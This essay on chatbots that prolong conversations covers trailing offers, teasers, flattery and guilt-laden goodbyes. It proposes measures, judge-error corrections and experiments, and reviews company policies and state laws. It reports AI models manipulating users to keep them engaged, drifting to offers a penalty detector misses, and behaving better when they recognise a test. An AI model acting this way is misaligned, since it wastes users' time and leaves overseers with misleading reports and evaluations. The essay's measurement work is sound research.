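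A chatbot can score high without letting a conversation end, because the rules accept "anything else?" and even a change of subject. It could pass by answering "Got it" with "By the way, let's talk about your cake tin." This is reasonable in a test of conversational skill, since people do both. The researchers also told the models to keep each turn to about one sentence, which leaves little room for an offer of more help at the end. Other researchers could reuse the conversations with stricter rules and without that instruction.

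The other test counts how many turns a chatbot needs to deliver what the user asked for. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) takes questions from two existing collections, one of varied requests and one of maths problems. After each reply, an LLM judge decides whether the chatbot has fully answered the original question, correctly or not. The count stops if it has; otherwise, the same LLM writes the user's next message. In the easy version, the simulated user only answers the chatbot's questions, and in the hard version the user also presses for a complete answer.

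Four unmodified open models averaged between 1.0 and 1.1 turns in both versions, so they were not delaying their answers with needless questions. But the collections were designed for single replies, which makes a low count likely. The count also stops once the answer is complete, so a chatbot that gave the oven temperature and then added the sponge-cake teaser to keep the user talking would still score a perfect 1.0.

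### Six proposed measures

A fuller test would also examine what comes after the answer. This table lists six proposed measures, which nobody has yet tried together.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing-offer rate | Completed answers followed by an unrequested offer or question in the same reply | All completed tasks |
| Useful-question share | Closing questions whose answer would change what the user originally asked for | All questions that close a reply |
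| Excess turns | Exchanges after the completed answer, until the user makes a new request | Average per completed task |
| Needless-teaser share | Hinted-at items that the chatbot could have given at once | All items it hinted at but didn't give |
| Clean-goodbye rate | Replies to a goodbye that contain no question, offer, hint or plea to stay | All goodbyes |
| Enthusiasm slope | Average rise in rated enthusiasm per turn | Average over all conversations |

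The first four depend on knowing when the chatbot has met the request. Researchers can write a short checklist for each task before the test. An email about a broken boiler, for example, has to describe the fault, ask for a repair and be ready to send. The task is complete at the first reply that satisfies the whole list. Someone then marks where the answer ends in that reply and counts anything after that point as an addition.

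Researchers can test whether a closing question is useful by giving the chatbot two plausible answers, such as Monday and Thursday for when the boiler broke, and checking whether the email changes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, similarly marks an assistant down for asking vague questions when it already knows enough to act, and for failing to ask when a request is ambiguous.

The count of excess turns should include only turns about the original task. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations about buying something. Users sent a second message in 23 of them, but continued with the same purchase in only 18. Counting all 23 would have overstated the number of conversations with relevant follow-ups by 28%. If the baker goes on to ask about train times, that is a new task and should not be counted.

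Accepting an offer produces an excess turn, even if the tenant is delighted with the firmer letter. The measure therefore shows how much longer conversations become, not how much time people waste. One exchange of thanks or goodbyes shouldn't count, because people normally end conversations that way.

To measure the needless-teaser share, researchers accept each hint and read the chatbot's reply. The chatbot could have given the promised information at once if it needed nothing more from the user and the information fits in, say, 50 words. That limit is arbitrary, so researchers should fix it before seeing any results. They should also record how often the promised information is missing or trivial.

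A goodbye can be "bye" or "thanks, that's everything". A reply is clean if it holds back no information and asks the user for nothing, such as "Take care!" or "Take care, and remember to turn the oven off". "Before you go, one more thing" isn't clean, because it holds back what the thing is. The farewell audit used 200 goodbyes per app, and the same number would be sensible here.

To measure the enthusiasm slope, researchers need a scripted user whose tone stays level and whose ideas don't improve. The chatbot has to continue from its own earlier replies, or the test would miss praise that builds on earlier praise. Raters then score each reply's enthusiasm from 0 to 10, in shuffled order and without knowing which turn it came from. The enthusiasm slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, plotted by turn. If five replies score 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8, the slope is 1.2 points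 per turn. A chatbot that scores 8 every time has a slope of zero, so researchers should also report the average score.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot completes 200 tasks and an LLM judge finds a trailing offer in 60 of them. The trailing-offer rate is 30%. A different set of 200 tasks would give a slightly different rate, and the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 37%.

The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose its sensitivity is 90%, which means that it detects 90% of real trailing offers, and its specificity is 95%, which means that it correctly clears 95% of replies without one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

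Corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%. So about 59 replies really contained an offer. The judge found 53 of them and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 141, for a total of 60 flagged replies.

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in this example, but they wouldn't for a chatbot that rarely makes offers. If the judge flagged 6% of a chatbot's replies, the corrected rate would be only about 1%.

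People have to estimate the judge's accuracy by labelling some replies themselves, which adds uncertainty. If they label 100 replies with an offer and 100 without, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about 21% to 38%. With 20 of each, the interval is about 12% to 41%. EUDAIMONIA used an even smaller sample to check how well its judge detects engagement hooks.

Comparing chatbots is harder still, because the judge may be less accurate on one than on another. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using the same accuracy estimates for different models can bias a comparison or even reverse it. Suppose a second chatbot makes offers in 40% of its replies but words them as statements, which the judge detects only 60% of the time. The judge would flag 27% of its replies, and the correction above would turn that into 26%. The second chatbot would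 then appear to make fewer offers than the first, whose figure is 29%, although it makes considerably more. Researchers should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately on each chatbot.

### How the scores can mislead

Researchers often have a language model play the user, but these simulated users can be far too agreeable. Naous and colleagues cite earlier work in which assistant models playing the user rarely ended a conversation. In their own tests, models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

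How often the user accepts offers can greatly distort the count of excess turns. Suppose a chatbot ends 90% of its replies with an offer, including the replies it gives after the user accepts one. It would average nine excess turns per task with a user who always accepts and 0.22 with a user who accepts one offer in five, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. (If *x* is the chance that a reply contains an offer and the user accepts it, the average is *x*/(1 − *x*).)

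One remedy is to use a model trained to imitate users. Naous and colleagues trained theirs on the human side of real conversations, including the points at which people stopped, and it was better than the assistant models at ending conversations at the right point. Another is to give the simulated user explicit rules. In *VitaBench* (2025), the user may leave only when the assistant has completed every task correctly or has said that it can't. A test of closure would also need a rule for how the user responds to further offers, such as accepting one in five. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the trailing-offer rate, which doesn't require simulating the user's response to the offer.

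Some conversations, such as a pirate story the user is enjoying or a chat about a break-up, have no clear end. To write a checklist for one, researchers would have to invent an end point that the user never had in mind. The clean-goodbye rate and the enthusiasm slope are better measures for these conversations because neither needs a checklist.

An abrupt chatbot can also score well. One that replies only "356" makes no trailing offers, but it doesn't mention that American recipes usually round the figure to 350. A chatbot that completes only the easiest 50 of 200 tasks may have a low trailing-offer rate because the other 150 don't count. Researchers should therefore publish the completion rate and usefulness ratings alongside the six measures. They should also report reply length, since a developer could eliminate offers by putting every possible extra into the answer.

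Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. A simulated user who asks for one fact, makes no typing errors and promptly says goodbye could easily give the test away. A company can check for this by comparing how often trailing offers appear in the test and in real conversations on similar topics. If the offers appear in 5% of test replies and 30% of real ones, the test is a poor guide to what users experience, whatever the reason for the gap. Outside researchers could make the same comparison using donated chat logs.

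### Deleting the last line at random

A low trailing-offer rate doesn't show that users are better off. A company could find out with a field experiment in its own product:

1. Randomly assign users to two groups for four weeks. Assigning whole users, not single replies, gives people time to get used to one version.
2. Run the same software on both groups' replies to detect trailing offers. Delete the offers in one group before the user sees them, and leave them in place in the other. Keep useful clarifying questions and safety advice in both.
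3. Record excess turns, new requests for help that the chatbot would have offered, and how many people still use the chatbot a month later.
4. The next day, ask a random sample of each group about a conversation in which the software had found an offer. Was the time well spent? Would they have liked it to end sooner, later or when it did?

If deleting the offers shortens conversations and people are at least as happy with how they spent their time, the offers were mostly padding. If more people in that group come back to ask for a firmer letter, or regret not getting one, at least some of the offers were useful. It wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign if a few more people said the conversation was too short. In Mastroianni's studies, people who said this were just as happy as those whose conversation ended when they wanted.

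Asking people the next day gives them time to find out whether the help was useful, and the delay probably doesn't distort their memory of when they wanted to stop. Mastroianni got similar results whether he asked immediately or several hours later.

If 80% of users normally say their time was well spent, the experiment would need about 6,500 responses in each group to detect a change of two percentage points. If one person in 20 responds, the company would have to ask 130,000 people per group, which the largest chatbot companies could easily do.

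A similar experiment on human conversation would be more awkward, because someone would have to interrupt the participants. In Scientific American's *People Literally Don’t Know When to Shut Up—or Keep Talking—Science Confirms*, the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley suggests ending some conversations when a participant first wants to stop and letting others run on. Researchers can delete a chatbot's last line without interrupting anyone, and users who want to continue can still type another question.

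The company could add a third group of users who get the teased information instead of the teaser. If they are happier than those who got neither, the chatbot should have included the information. The company should also compare how many people in each group answer the survey, because those most annoyed by the chatbot's questions may be the least likely to respond.

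## What reduces these habits: training changes, break reminders and rules

The easiest remedy to try is an instruction such as "Stop when you've answered, and don't offer to do anything else", which a user can type into the chat or a company can put in its product's system prompt. ChatGPT's settings also let people choose a style and adjust its warmth and use of emojis, according to OpenAI's release notes. Those settings may make the chatbot less effusive, but they don't directly address the offers it makes at the end of an answer.

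### How long an instruction lasts

Chatbots can follow an instruction less closely as a conversation gets longer. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. Those models are old, so the figure is a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the result suggests testing an instruction at the thirtieth reply as well as the first.

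A long conversation can also push out an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, ChatGPT shortens the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages. This could remove a request made in the first message. A request saved in the settings should last longer, provided the product sends it to the model each time.

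A developer's instructions may also conflict with a user's, and the *Model Spec* ranks the developer's higher. Under that ranking, if a developer tells the model to end every reply with a question, the model should keep doing so even when a user asks it to stop.

The main objection to a blanket ban is that it also removes good offers, such as the firmer letter for the tenant with the broken boiler. A better instruction would be "Put short tips in the answer, and offer more only when it would take real work." This is harder to follow and check because it requires the chatbot to use judgment.

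### Penalising the offer during training

A developer can make the change more permanent by subtracting reward points from replies that end with a needless offer. In the earlier example of preference training, an offer added 0.2 points, and training raised the share of replies with one from 20% to about 65%. If the developer subtracts 0.3 points, an offer lowers the reward by 0.1 points overall, and the same training reduces the share from 20% to about 8%.

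The penalty only works on offers that the developer's software recognises. Suppose the software catches every offer phrased as a question but misses those phrased as statements, such as "If you want, I can write a firmer letter," and that a tenth of the original offers were statements. Training would then discourage the questions and encourage the statements. About 21% of replies would still end with an offer, roughly the same as before training. But the software would find offers in only 6.5% of replies, so the developer could easily report a large improvement that had not happened.

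People need to read a sample of replies after training to check for offers in new wording. The penalty should apply only when the answer is complete, or the chatbot may stop asking questions it needs to ask, such as whether the boiler broke on Monday.

Grading whole conversations avoids some of this trouble because it penalises a wasted turn however the chatbot worded the reply that caused it. CollabLLM, which graded simulated conversations this way, reduced the time people spent by about a tenth and raised their satisfaction. A developer could also ask users the next day whether the help was useful and train on their answers. Delayed feedback would suit the firmer letter, because the tenant may not know for a week whether it helped. But few people answer surveys, and someone who had a long conversation may not remember which reply wasted their time.

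After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback. It also said it was working on better ways to tell whether answers are useful in the long run, beyond whether people like them at first. It didn't describe the new measures, so outsiders can't tell how much they changed the training rewards.

### What OpenAI promises

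OpenAI makes its clearest promise about engagement in the same statement. It says its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and that it cares more about whether they leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, since a padded conversation doesn't automatically raise them. But users were more likely to come back daily to the GPT-4o version that flattered them, so a company that relies on return visits could repeat the mistake of releasing such a model.

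The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* has rules for individual replies. The assistant should ask relevant questions to adapt to the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". If a user says "Talk to you later!", the assistant should say goodbye. Asking whether it can help with anything else counts as a violation.

The rule is almost the reverse when the user says only "thank you". The assistant may reply "Anything else I can help you with?" but not "Talk to you later!", because the user may not have finished. It should also avoid lines such as "Enjoy!" until the user has signalled the end. These rules protect a user who says goodbye, but otherwise they tend to keep the conversation open.

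Several approved replies end with offers. In one, the assistant declines to reproduce a children's book and instead offers a summary or a list of characters, which is sensible because the user hasn't got what they wanted. When someone asks for the capital of France, the approved answer is just one sentence naming Paris. The rule about questions seems to exclude the sponge-cake teaser, because it doesn't help tailor the answer to the baker.

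Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can explicitly override the rule about goodbyes. A companion app could, for example, have the model ask one more question whenever a user signs off. The app would still have to follow higher-priority rules, including one that discourages language likely to make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's notes on later updates, up to August 2026, don't mention a change to the rules on questions and goodbyes.

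OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since a long tutoring session may be worth the time. But it leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial, and the company doesn't say how it decides.

OpenAI published this nine days after it had toned down the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the *Model Spec*, partly because training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something contrary to it. GPT-6-Astra failed about half as many of EUDAIMONIA's checks on opening messages as GPT-4o did, but that doesn't show how much closing hooks have declined.

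### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's constitution relies more on general principles. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off.

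These passages give Claude a reason to avoid teasers but no rule about how to end an answer. Claude can therefore still end with a useful offer, though people may disagree about which offers are useful.

Claude's record is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 used engagement hooks in over a third of the replies that EUDAIMONIA checked for them, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of seven models at noticing that a user was wrapping up. Neither result shows what the constitution changed, because that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

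### Reminders to take a break

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since 4 August 2025. OpenAI's example reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons underneath are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label mentions a break, and the second could be mistaken for a request to rate the conversation. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but it didn't say how long a session must last before one appears or how many people stop chatting after seeing one.

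Some US states now require companion chatbots to give reminders, usually every three hours. At one turn a minute, the first reminder would arrive after 180 turns. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people averaged 5.3 minutes a day. A three-hour reminder might help someone who has spent an evening on a roleplay, but it won't reach the person who asked about an oven.

Such measures have been used for longer in gambling, where messages alone have worked poorly. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up that told online slot players they had just played 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many people stopped at that point as before the pop-up was introduced, but they were only about 1% of those who saw it.

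Forcing people to wait has had stronger effects, though not always good ones. A five-second pause between bets removed the usual difference in persistence between problem gamblers and others. But when Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016) interrupted students playing simulated blackjack, longer breaks left them with a stronger craving to continue. During a break, people may reconsider whether to keep playing or start looking forward to the next hand.

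Slowing the game also works if the change is large enough. Limiting online roulette to one spin a minute reduced how much people gambled, while slowing Australian machines from 3.5 to 5 seconds a spin made no significant difference.

Britain chose a much milder limit. Since October 2021, each spin on an online slot there has had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and operators may not offer autoplay, which keeps spinning until the player stops it. The same rules forbid celebrating disguised losses, though many popular slots still play winning sounds after them. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, later reported that play had become less intense. That is encouraging, but the rules applied to every online slot at once, so the regulator had no comparison group. It is also hard to separate the effect of the speed limit from that of the autoplay ban.

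Overall, friction worked better than information, mainly when the friction was heavy. Heavy friction is a problem for chatbots because a delay slows useful replies as much as padding. Chai's conversations became 6% shorter when replies arrived two seconds late, but waiting a minute for each answer would make a chatbot nearly useless for fixing a computer program.

The ban on autoplay is a better model because it makes the player choose each new round. A chatbot already waits for the user, but teasers and suggested messages leave the user less to decide. If they were removed, a user who has another question could still ask it.

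Leaving out teasers is also less paternalistic than forcing a break, because it doesn't stop anyone from talking. An adult enjoying a pirate story doesn't need a company to decide when they've had enough, and someone talking through a bereavement might experience a compulsory pause as a rejection. Askell and colleagues note that people find paternalism and moralizing disrespectful. A company could also let people switch ordinary offers back on, which would meet most of the remaining objection.

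### What state laws require

The American laws mostly concern companions, and they differ considerably in how far they go.

| State | Takes effect | Regular reminder | Limits on prolonging conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human | None |
| California | January 2026 | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | None |
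| Washington | January 2027 | Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, that the chatbot isn't human | For minors, no manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship |
| Oregon | January 2027 | At least every three hours for minors, to take a break | For minors, no rewards meant to maximise time and no emotional manipulation to stop them leaving |

New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires its notice at the start of a conversation as well, though it doesn't require this more than once a day. The notice doesn't include a reminder to take a break. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the penalty at up to $15,000 a day. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

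Oregon's law, *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546*, comes closest to the gambling comparison. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", with the purpose of maximising their time with a companion. Praise could count as an affirmation, but someone would have to show that it was meant to maximise that time, which is difficult if the praise came from ordinary preference training.

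Both new laws also address goodbyes. In Washington, a chatbot may not use guilt or pressure to make a minor stay, according to OPB's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026). Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* describes a ban on simulated distress or abandonment intended to stop a minor from ending a conversation. These rules fit the chatbot that claimed to exist solely for its user, but they fit "before you go, I want to say one more thing" much less well because that line expresses no distress. That line kept people talking longest in the farewell experiments.

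Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on the state. California covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT has many other uses, so it may well be covered. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that New York exempts systems used primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency. The company behind a general assistant therefore has a better argument for exemption there. Washington excludes general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

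Even if all four laws covered ChatGPT, none would clearly forbid it from giving an oven temperature and then offering to convert the rest of the recipe. Nebraska and Idaho also passed chatbot laws in 2026. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the year's state laws as mostly about disclosure, with restrictions on sexual content and requirements for handling crises.

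### Regulators, courts and a rule that California dropped

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. The answers could reveal what the companies knew and intended, which transcripts can't show. But the orders don't prohibit any kind of chatbot reply.

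The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. One unnecessary turn in a harmless conversation falls far short of that. The EU has gone further with social media. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A regulator can therefore object to a design as well as to particular content, but the finding doesn't settle how the law would treat a chatbot's closing line.

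In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her case concerned the design of the apps, so it may encourage similar claims against chatbot companies. Claimants would still have to prove an injury and connect it to the chatbot's design. That might be possible for a teenager whose companion chatbot repeatedly begged her to stay, but it is very unlikely for someone who stayed 20 seconds longer because of a teaser.

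The rule that came closest to covering trailing offers never became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of the bill, which would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have restricted rewards that arrived at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, much like Skinner's variable schedules. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill for this reason.

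Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed the bill, and the committee warned that it raised free-speech issues. The wording was also very broad, since "Let me know if you need anything else" encourages a response, and so does the offer of a firmer letter. By July, the bill targeted only engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). The version the governor signed in October contains neither rule.
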